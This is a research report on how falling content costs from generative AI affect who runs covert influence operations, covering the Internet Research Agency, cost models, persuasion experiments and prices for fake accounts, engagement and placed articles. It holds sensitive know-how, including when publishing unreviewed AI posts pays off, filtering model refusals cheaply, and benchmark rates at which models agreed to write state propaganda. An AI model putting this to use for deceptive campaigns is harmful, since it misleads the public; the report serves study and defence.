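# How Falling Costs Change Who Runs Influence Operations

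## What is an influence operation, and who ran them before generative AI?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. Governments, political parties and hired firms have run such operations on social media since at least the early 2010s, and for most of that time they relied on paid staff to write their posts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has removed much of that expense. It may also have changed who runs the operations, how large they are and how much skill they take, but that depends partly on what operators were paying for before it arrived.

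This report uses the definition from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a 2023 study by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues at Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the AI company OpenAI. Under this definition, the message can be true or false, and anyone can spread it. A true story posted by an invented person can be part of an influence operation, but a false story that a minister tells under her own name is not. The operator also doesn't have to change anyone's mind. Some operations try to rouse people who already agree. Others only try to distract an audience from an awkward subject, and the quality of each post matters much less for these.

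An influence operation conceals who is behind it. This distinguishes it from open propaganda, such as a state broadcaster airing its government's line under its own logo, and from ordinary campaigning, such as a party buying advertisements in its own name. A party that invents citizens to praise it is running an influence operation. Spam is also deceptive, but spammers want a sale or a click and don't care what the reader believes.

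Influence operations overlap with spam because the same accounts can be used for both. In a 2022 collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment, the analyst Jacob Wallis describes 940 Twitter accounts that Twitter attributed to the Chinese state in 2019. Together they had posted 3.6 million tweets. Some had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched in coordination to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests, at times that matched Beijing office hours. Wallis and his colleagues suspected that a proxy for the government had bought these accounts second-hand.

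### The parts of an operation: the Internet Research Agency

Somebody has to plan an influence operation, produce its content, and obtain accounts to post from. The operator then has to distribute the content through channels such as followers, advertisements, and willing news outlets. If a client is paying, the operator also has to report what the money bought.

The Internet Research Agency had all of these parts. It was a company in St Petersburg that registered with the Russian government in 2013 and became known as the "troll factory". Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose Concord companies held Russian government contracts, funded it. Much of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. That is a prosecutor's account, but former employees and Russian journalists described much the same organisation.

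Planning included fieldwork. Prosecutors alleged that two employees toured nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence, after telling visa officials that the trip was personal. In 2016, staff posing as Americans began talking to a Texas activist, who advised them to focus on "purple states", which either party might win. The phrase then became part of their working instructions.

The agency divided its writers, whom it called specialists, into day and night shifts to suit American time zones, and gave them lists of US holidays. Managers issued guidance on the mix of text, graphics and video, and checked whether posts looked authentically American. In September 2016 an internal reviewer criticised the specialist behind a Facebook group named "Secured Borders" for attacking Hillary Clinton too rarely. Lyudmila Savchuk, who took a job at the agency to expose it, told The World (2019)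 that hundreds of mostly young Russians worked there in rotation, in separate departments. According to SPYSCAPE's *Inside Russia's Notorious 'Internet Research Agency' Troll Farm*, her quota for a shift was five political posts, ten non-political ones and 150 to 200 comments.

Reports of the agency's headcount vary. Wallace House's summary of Adrian Chen's feature for The New York Times Magazine gives a figure of 400 employees, working 12-hour shifts. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) reports that the Russian magazine RBC counted more than 250 employees, up to 90 of them on the US desk at its peak. The indictment's figure for the US project is similar, at more than 80 people by July 2016.

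Reports of pay vary just as much. A recruitment advertisement from August 2013, which Hettena translated in *The Origins of the Internet Research Agency*, offered 25,960 rubles a month, or 1,180 per eight-hour shift, with free food. Alan Baskayev, who worked nights, put his salary at 50,000 rubles ($860) in The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Troll Describes Night Shift as 'Bacchanalia'* (2017). RBC's sources gave 80,000 to 120,000 rubles ($1,400 to $2,100) for the US desk. These figures aren't directly comparable because the dates and jobs differ, but writing for Americans seems to have paid better than commenting on Russian websites.

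Setting up accounts took a different kind of work. The U.S. Department of Justice described hundreds of social media accounts and hundreds of email addresses under false names. The agency rented servers inside the United States to hide its staff's location, and used real Americans' Social Security numbers and birth dates to open PayPal accounts.

The agency built audiences over years and, from 2015, spent thousands of dollars a month on advertisements to enlarge them. By 2016 many of its groups had hundreds of thousands of followers, and a Twitter account posing as the Tennessee Republican Party had more than 100,000. One batch of advertisements, promoting pro-Trump rallies in Florida, reached more than 59,000 Facebook users, and about 8,300 of them clicked. Staff also sent press releases to over thirty media outlets and asked the administrators of large political groups to publicise their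 events. They paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to portray Clinton in a prison uniform.

The agency reported regularly to Prigozhin's side. Staff compiled figures on audience size, likes, comments and reposts, and the agency's director met Prigozhin in person. The agency also sent Concord a budget, which exceeded 73 million rubles ($1.25 million) for September 2016. Concord moved the money through about fourteen bank accounts and labelled it as payment for software support. The proposed budget from 2016 to mid-2018 was about $35 million, according to a second criminal case, against the woman accused of keeping the books, described in Nextgov's *DOJ charges Russian national in $35M election influence plot* (2018). On the day of the first indictment, she billed Concord for roughly another $250,000, according to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*. These sums covered all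 of what Concord called Project Lakhta, including work aimed at Russians and at other countries, so they overstate the cost of the American operation.

### The operators known before 2022

The agency was effectively a state contractor, a private company doing political work with money from a man who had business with the government. State agencies also ran their own operations. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, published a news site called Inside Syria Media Center under the bylines of invented journalists, and sympathetic outlets reprinted its articles.

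Commercial firms, including some otherwise ordinary marketing and public relations companies, sold the same service to anyone who would pay. This trade is known as influence-for-hire. Wallis, in the Carnegie Endowment collection, cites an Oxford Internet Institute estimate of $60 million spent on such services since 2009. The estimate probably covers only the contracts that came to light, since it is less than twice Project Lakhta's proposed budget for two and a half years.

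Parties and politicians targeted voters in their own countries. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas that Goldstein and colleagues describe as linked to Brazilian lawmakers, President Jair Bolsonaro, and two of his sons. In 2021 Twitter removed a campaign that supported Tanzania's government and had filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts.

The last group wanted advertising revenue. During the 2016 US election, entrepreneurs in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, filled Facebook groups and websites with American political content because angry partisans clicked on it. Operators in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia did the same with nationalist and often Islamophobic pages during Australia's 2019 election, and another operator ran a similar business from Israel. These publishers are borderline cases of influence operations because they misled people about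 who was speaking, but posted political opinions to attract clicks rather than to persuade.

Different kinds of groups were therefore already running influence operations before generative AI. Between 2016 and 2022, Meta (Facebook's owner) and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations originating in dozens of countries, not counting those that went undetected. Companies and research groups publish takedown reports about operations they have disrupted. The appearance of a hired firm or political party in a recent report doesn't prove that AI led it to start running influence operations.

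### The Breakout Scale

Most operations reached few people, and investigators needed a way to identify the ones that reached more. Clicks and shares are poor evidence of changed opinions. Christopher Bail and colleagues compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts to users who had not, and found no substantial effects on their political attitudes in late 2017.

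The Breakout Scale rates an influence operation by how far it has spread, not by whether it persuaded anyone. Ben Nimmo set it out in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020) for investigators who have to judge an operation while it is still running and cannot know what its operator hoped to achieve. It uses only evidence that others can observe and check.

| Category | What has happened |
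|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or through several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

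Reaching Category Four or higher depends largely on people outside the operation, such as an editor who picks up a story or a candidate who repeats it. An operation can reach Category Six, the top category, by prompting concrete action, even if its audience is small. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Under the scale's wording, this counts as concrete action and therefore as Category Six, however many people came.

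The scale suits operations meant to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that it is poorly suited to operations that don't seek wide exposure, such as those in which fake personas join a community and build relationships there. A low rating may be weak evidence of whether such an operation worked.

### What researchers expected cheap content to do

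The argument that AI would change who runs these operations predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made it about attacks in general, including hacking and armed drones as well as propaganda. The report based its argument on a few properties of the technology. An AI system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. It is scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. AI software also spreads easily from one user to another.

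*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) forecast how AI would change attacks if adequate defences did not develop. If efficient systems spread, more people would be able to mount an attack, and if those systems were also scalable, existing attackers could attack much more often. Both changes would lower the cost of each attempt, making it worthwhile to pursue targets that would not previously have repaid the effort. The report's example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim. Researching the victim and writing something plausible took skilled labour, and automation could remove even the need to speak the victim's language. The report applied the same reasoning to political threats that required human labour, including the possibility of personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts.

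Goldstein and colleagues applied this logic to language models, which generate text, in a January 2023 report that followed an October 2021 workshop of thirty specialists. They expected cheaper propaganda to bring in a larger and more diverse group of propagandists. They also expected hired firms to matter more, because a firm that automated its writing would gain an edge over competitors, and because marketing companies have legitimate uses for language models, so it would be hard to deny them access. Campaigns would become easier to scale up, and better tools would let less skilled operators work with less supervision. Varied text would replace the copied-and-pasted messages that had exposed many networks.

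The paper cited some early evidence that one person could do this. A researcher had adapted a freely available model to the style of the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there. A Harvard medical student had submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. Both cases show that one person could produce and post the material, but neither involved trying to hold an audience for months while evading a platform's investigators. The paper described its scenarios as possibilities rather than inevitabilities.

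Sceptics replied early on that content had always been cheap. The Internet Research Agency's figures give this some support. The agency advertised 1,180 rubles a shift, and Savchuk's quota was at least 165 items, so each post or comment cost about seven rubles in wages, or about twenty US cents at 2013 exchange rates. The two figures come from different years and most of the items were short comments, but the order of magnitude is hard to dispute. If writing was that cheap, would-be operators who stayed out probably lacked something else, such as accounts that survived or an audience that listened. Goldstein and colleagues partly concede this when they say that success depends on resources and on getting content in front of the target.

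The reply is weaker for work that needed fluency or length. The GRU's invented journalists were exposed after they began plagiarising one another. When Internet Research Agency operatives later hired real freelancers to write for their websites, the freelancers investigated their employer and helped to expose the operation. Operators like these had little access to good long-form writing in a foreign language, and buying it carried a risk of discovery on top of the wages.

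## How much does AI save on content?

If an Internet Research Agency post cost only about twenty cents in wages, using a language model may not save much. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) tests this with a small economic model. The economic model covers only generation cost, which is what an operator pays to produce one usable piece of content, and its standard case is a short social media post.

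A post written by a person costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts written in an hour. Musser took both figures from Russian operations. Job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour, depending on the exchange rate and the length of the working week. In 2022 a similar operation, Cyber Front Z, offered a reporter for the St Petersburg news site Fontanka a job at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the Internet Research Agency had asked its Twitter writers for five or six posts an hour. Combining these figures gives a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 a post. Sampling at random across the ranges for wages and output gives an average of $0.44.

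In the AI version, a model drafts posts and a person picks out the ones worth publishing, perhaps after a light edit. The reviewer works α times faster than a writer would, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages. Running the model adds IC, the inference cost of one draft. Only a proportion p of the drafts is usable, so the operator pays for 1/p drafts, on average, to get one post:

cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

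Suppose a writer earns $5 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, so each post costs $0.50. A reviewer on the same wage works five times as fast, checking fifty drafts an hour at $0.10 each. If the model costs $0.01 per draft and three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs $0.11 divided by 0.75, or just under $0.15.

| How the operator produces posts | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| A person writes them | $0.50 |
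| A model drafts them and a person reviews them | $0.147 |
| The same, with a model that costs nothing to run | $0.133 |
| A model drafts them and nobody reviews them | $0.013 |

Because IC is so small, using AI is cheaper than hiring a writer roughly whenever α is greater than 1/p. If a reviewer works five times faster than a writer, AI still saves money when almost four in five of its drafts are thrown away. Musser let α vary between 2 and 10 and found that AI broke even, on average, when a quarter of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Nearly all of that uncertainty is due to α, the least well supported number in his cost model. It is based on studies of programmers using code-completion tools, and propagandists may review posts faster or slower than programmers review code. Even so, in a companion article for CSET, the Georgetown research centre where he worked,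 Musser noted that AI was cheaper in almost every simulation once half its drafts were usable.

If at least three-quarters of drafts are usable, the expected saving is about two-thirds of the cost of content. Over ten million posts, that comes to more than $3 million, though the 95% interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few operators work at that scale. Musser estimated that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had exceeded ten million tweets, based on the data Twitter released on the operations it removed between October 2018 and December 2021.

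A small operator saves much less money. At thirty cents a post, a campaign of 10,000 posts saves about $3,000, which would rarely decide whether somebody runs an operation. The time saved matters more. In the worked example, one person would need 1,000 hours to write those posts, or about six months of full-time work. Reviewing enough AI drafts to get the same number would take 267 hours, or less than seven weeks, which makes a campaign feasible for somebody with no staff.

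Operators also don't need a large budget to have their own model. Musser put the cost of fine-tuning an existing open-weight model, or adapting it with further training, at $600. In the worked example, an operator would recover that after about 1,700 posts, excluding hardware costs. Training a model from scratch, at an assumed $4.6 million, would cost less overall than fine-tuning only for campaigns of around 410 million posts. A government therefore gains little advantage from being able to pay to train its own model.

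### Cheaper models and unread posts

Musser based IC on what the AI companies OpenAI and Cohere charged in 2023. Both priced text by the token, a fragment usually shorter than a word, and he allowed forty tokens per post. This gave $0.0006 to $0.0024 per draft, and he raised the upper limit to $0.024 to allow for operators who run a model less efficiently on their own machines. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the cost of an entire political conversation with a chatbot at about $0.05.

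Any price cut since then can only slightly lower the cost of a reviewed post. In the worked example, the reviewer accounts for ten of the eleven cents spent on each draft, so a free model would save only a little over one cent per usable post. To get far below thirteen cents per usable post, the operator has to pay reviewers less, speed them up, find a model that writes fewer bad drafts, or stop reviewing.

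Publishing everything unread cuts the cost to about a cent, but one post in four is then bad. Some networks on Twitter have posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that nobody was checking. A bad post can harm the operator, for instance by exposing an account that took months to build. In the worked example, reviewing costs $0.10 per draft and one draft in four is bad, so the operator pays $0.40 for each mistake that review prevents. Skipping review makes sense if the average mistake does less than $0.40 of damage. If 95% of drafts were usable, the threshold would rise to $2, so better models make publishing without review more attractive. Musser thought that full automation could already work for campaigns that only aim to distract.

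A second model can also review the drafts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a chatbot that worked political arguments into everyday conversations. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether each argument fitted naturally. If an argument in the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model to choose the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies. At one cent per draft, twelve candidates cost about as much as the human reviewer in the worked example, but at a tenth of a cent per draft they cost only about one cent in total. Falling model prices could matter most here, because they make it affordable to generate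 many drafts and have software discard the worst.

### Translation, images, voice and video

The same equation gives the most an operator should pay for one draft in any medium. Rearranged, it says that AI is cheaper as long as

IC < (w/L) × (p − 1/α)

For the posts in the worked example, AI saves money as long as a draft costs less than about 27 cents, many times what text cost even in 2023. The limit is higher for content that takes people longer to make. A video editor, also on $5 an hour, might need four hours to make a short clip by hand, at a cost of $20. If checking and touching up a generated clip takes a fifth of that time, it costs $4. AI is then cheaper at any price up to $6 per attempt if half of the generated clips are usable, but only up to $1 if a quarter are. Below one in five, even a free video generator wouldn't save money, because checking and touching up enough clips to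 get a usable one would cost more than making it by hand.

Musser suggested treating a designer's touch-up work on an image as part of the review. Retouching is slower than reading a sentence, so α is probably lower for pictures and video than for text, and the usable share matters more. A synthetic voice saves little labour for an operator who already employs a fluent speaker, because reading a short script aloud takes only minutes. It is worth more to an operator who has no such speaker, or who wants to imitate a particular person.

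A good translation model mainly lowers the wage an operator has to pay, because the operator can avoid the higher pay that the Internet Research Agency's US desk seems to have received. But reviewers who can't read the target language can't tell which drafts are usable. The operator can either hire fluent reviewers, who would need far fewer hours than fluent writers, or publish posts without knowing quite what they say.

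### How many drafts are usable?

Early evidence on the usable share comes from GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues collected six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans about the articles' claims. Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

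One of the researchers then checked whether each of the eighteen machine-written articles made the intended claim, and sixteen did. That would put p at 0.89, but the test is generous because an article can make its point and still be clumsy or contain an obvious mistake. With the two failures removed, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. When Goldstein and colleagues also improved the prompts and kept only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. A person fluent in English could do all of this quickly.

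In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 people messages from 24 language models of very different sizes. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. In the cost equation, a bigger model gives the operator more usable drafts but doesn't make each one much more convincing.

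*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. A single message from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 moved support for a policy by about two to four points on a 101-point scale, about as much as a message written by an ordinary person. In two of the experiments, some participants read a message that another person had chosen as the best of five AI messages. This selection added 0.94 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Reviewers seem more useful for catching failures than for finding unusually persuasive posts, and catching failures is the part of their job that software can most easily take over.

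Readers are also bad at spotting machine-written posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from ones written by people. They were also slightly worse at recognising that a tweet was false when GPT-3 had written it.

The more serious limit today may be that some models refuse. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. A response counted as compliant if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. Compliance in July 2026 ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Only Anthropic's three models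 complied less than 25% of the time, the average break-even point in Musser's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models complied about half the time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, two-thirds of the time.

These rates are not estimates of p, because a compliant post can still be unusable and the prompts covered only the most harmful claims. The same models agreed to write between 70% and 100% of posts about uncontroversial political facts, so an operator with milder messages would meet fewer refusals. Refusals also add little to the cost of content if software discards them. If a model complies with one request in four and three-quarters of the resulting posts are usable, a usable post in the worked example costs $0.59 when a person reads every response, which is more than writing it by hand. The cost falls to $0.19 when software removes the refusals first. However, repeated attempts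 give the provider more chances to notice and ban the account.

### Conversations

Chatbots can also hold conversations, which were much more expensive when people had to conduct them. The large experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly study these conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The messages shifted agreement by about seven percentage points and the conversations by about ten. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

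The most important finding for who can run influence operations is that Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its effect rose from about six points to nine after Hackenburg and colleagues added their system for choosing between candidate replies. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The facts were often wrong, but that is no drawback for an operator willing to lie. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under others.

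Personalisation, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had predicted would be a major threat, added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages rather than using a generic one, or from interaction. The second finding conflicts with the *Science* results, but the *Science* experiments were unusually large, and their comparison between conversation and text is probably more reliable.

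Researchers also disagree about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found essentially no difference (Hedges' g = 0.02, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect), though results varied widely between studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in live conversation against people with strong incentives to win. AI moved opinions by about 14 points relative to a control conversation, compared with 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. Coaching with the same AI raised the debaters' figure to 9.7.

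AI's lead over the debaters came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it only tied with the coached debaters. Social media comments are usually short, so an operator who uses AI to write them shouldn't expect it to outdo a world-class debater. But the people operators employed were probably more like the crowd workers, and the restricted AI was about twice as persuasive as those workers. AI may therefore give an operator with ordinary staff skill as well as cheap labour.

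AI also saves more on conversations than on posts. The conversations in these experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a person earning $5 an hour and handling one at a time would cost about $1.17 in wages per conversation. Chen and colleagues reported an inference cost of five cents. An operator who reviewed each reply would lose the speed that makes AI persuasive, so the operator has to accept the model's mistakes.

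When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This fading matters less if the operator wants people to act immediately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The AI versions that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Cheap AI conversation may therefore be more useful for mobilising sympathisers than for converting opponents.

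Participants in all of these experiments were paid. The chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much that can matter. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose AI assistant for eight weeks. One group's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations, against 0.36 for participants who had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the argument, and even those who did moved much less than the survey participants. This isn't a direct test of an influence operation, which doesn't control its targets' chatbots, but an operator who messages strangers also has to find a way to start the conversation.

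### What the cost model leaves out

Musser's equation measures savings compared with paying a writer, so the $3 million excludes the benefits of more fluent or varied text. An operator whose staff write awkward English may gain more from fluency than from lower costs, and varied wording helps a network avoid detection.

The equation also assumes that operators choose the cheapest method, and Musser doubted that they all do. Government departments that gain status from having more staff may not want to replace them. Influence-for-hire firms have a stronger reason to cut costs. Convenience matters too. Deepfakes, or realistic fabricated video and images, remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, although analysts in the 2010s had predicted a wave of them. AI-generated images became common only once anyone could make them by typing a description.

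The largest omission is the cost of everything after the content is made, including the accounts that post it and the work of finding an audience. For example, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a political chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents for the AI.

Chen and colleagues calculated that these conversations would cost $74 per persuaded voter if they worked as well as the ones in their surveys. Other ways of recruiting people brought this down to as little as $48, compared to $100 for conventional video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot loses none of its effect outside a survey and that an advertisement loses 99%, the most pessimistic answer from the twelve experts the researchers consulted. The median expert expected an advertisement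 to keep about 14% of its effect, in which case conventional advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

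## What does the rest of an operation cost?

Besides content, operators need accounts to post from, and many buy likes, followers, or access to somebody else's audience. All of these have market prices. Accounts are nearly as cheap as text, but the attention of real people is still expensive.

### Accounts

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they let anyone open an account. Vendors get around this check with banks of thousands of SIM cards and openly sell the verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), a daily record of the price of one verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

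COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers identified seventeen vendors and concentrated on those with the most web traffic. A script collects prices and stock for each combination of country and platform. The researchers then average the prices, giving more weight to those with more verifications on offer. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages, from data collected between July 2024 and July 2025:

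| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Japanese and Australian phone numbers are expensive because SIM cards cost more in those countries and buyers have to show photo ID. Vendors can spread the cost of a SIM card by using it for hundreds of platforms. Numbers cost more for messaging apps than for other platforms. A US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and eight cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggested in The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly.

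WhatsApp and Telegram accounts also have visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, few readers would notice that an account commenting on an American election came from Russia. The Cambridge researchers examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. The visible phone numbers may explain this difference.

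The researchers think that demand from influence operations drove the increases. The pattern is consistent with this, but the index doesn't identify buyers, and others may also want local numbers at election time. A 15% increase in WhatsApp's average price would add only about fifteen cents, which would hardly deter anyone.

List prices understate the real cost because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid ten cents per attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first provider and 11 cents from the second. Even the higher figure is small next to the cost of the text, which comes to $7.50 for an account that publishes fifty reviewed posts at the fifteen cents each in Musser's worked example.

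A newly verified account has no followers or history, and some operators seem to buy older accounts instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower", which a probably Russian operation used to pose as a news outlet. The page was previously called "Farmtown5". The index also leaves out much of what governments do, because state operators often use their own infrastructure.

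### Likes, comments and followers

Vendors also sell fake engagement that makes posts look popular. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested this market since 2019 by buying engagement for non-political posts and tracking how much of it platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) covers the latest round of tests, which ran from September to November 2025.

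Researchers created 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts, and bought engagement from ten providers. For €252, they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from more than 30,000 fake accounts, at an average price of about a quarter of a euro cent each. The €252 total is best treated as approximate because their report gives the same figure for a separate advertising test.

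| Platform | Fake accounts removed within five weeks | Fake engagement removed within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the report gives both) |

On average, platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. They were worse at removing the engagement those accounts had produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the bots but left most of their likes and comments in place. Purchased engagement also arrived more slowly, with 76.5% delivered within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024.

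Disposable accounts cost little to replace when a platform removes them. Ready-made X accounts cost about 1.3 euro cents each in the experiment. If X removes 82% of them, a seller has to buy between five and six for each one that survives, which costs about seven cents in total. An operator who has spent months gathering followers for one account loses far more when a platform removes it.

The vendors don't seem to be getting rich. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced some of the researchers' cryptocurrency payments and found that one Russian provider's address had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, an average of about $390 each. The provider probably has other addresses, so this total is a minimum. Most of what commercial bots promoted, such as cryptocurrency scams, was unrelated to politics.

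These purchases raise the numbers displayed beside a post. The experiment shows that fake popularity is cheap, but it didn't measure whether any real people saw the posts as a result, so it doesn't show that influence is cheap.

### Advertisements, articles and influencers

OpenAI found an unusually clear example of how much an existing audience matters. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, so they cost essentially the same to write. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

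Operators without followers can buy advertisements. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements run from purchased accounts and got 206,234 views, about 1,600 per euro, but only 200 likes. Clicks cost much more than views. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) examines leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that the European Union sanctioned in July 2023. After the sanctions, the agency's propaganda advertisements in the EU still earned Meta at least $338,000, by CheckFirst's estimate, and produced over 123,000 clicks, at roughly $2.75 per click.

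News outlets sell space to operators too. In 2026 several newsrooms published prices from the leaked files of a Russian network that its members call "the Company". According to Forbidden Stories, a journalism organisation that worked on the leak, Prigozhin controlled the network until his death in 2023, when Russia's foreign intelligence service took over. The network often spent more than $300,000 a month on placing articles.

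The price per article depended heavily on the country. iStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) reports payments of $220 to $800 per article to African outlets. Africa Confidential's *How Moscow wages social media war* (2026) gives a similar range, $250 to $700, for 700 stories in the first nine months of 2024. In Argentina the range was $350 to $3,100, according to MercoPress' *Leak reveals Russian campaign to discredit Milei through Argentine media outlets* (2026). The network recorded spending $283,100 there on just over 250 articles, or about $1,100 each. The highest price Forbidden Stories found was $10,000, for an article on Libya.

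These are the network's own figures, and somebody may have padded them. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that most of the Argentine outlets told investigators they had received no money and that news agencies, consultants or other intermediaries had submitted the articles. Two sources admitted to being paid. In the Central African Republic, the journalist Ephrem Yalike told Forbidden Stories that he had earned €45 per article, well below the prices in the files. The leak is therefore better evidence of what the Company budgeted than of what editors and journalists received.

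If the Argentine prices are roughly right, AI makes little difference to the cost of a placed article. Suppose a writer paid $5 an hour takes five hours to write one. The writing costs $25 and the placement $1,100, so cutting the cost of writing by 70% would save less than 2% of the total.

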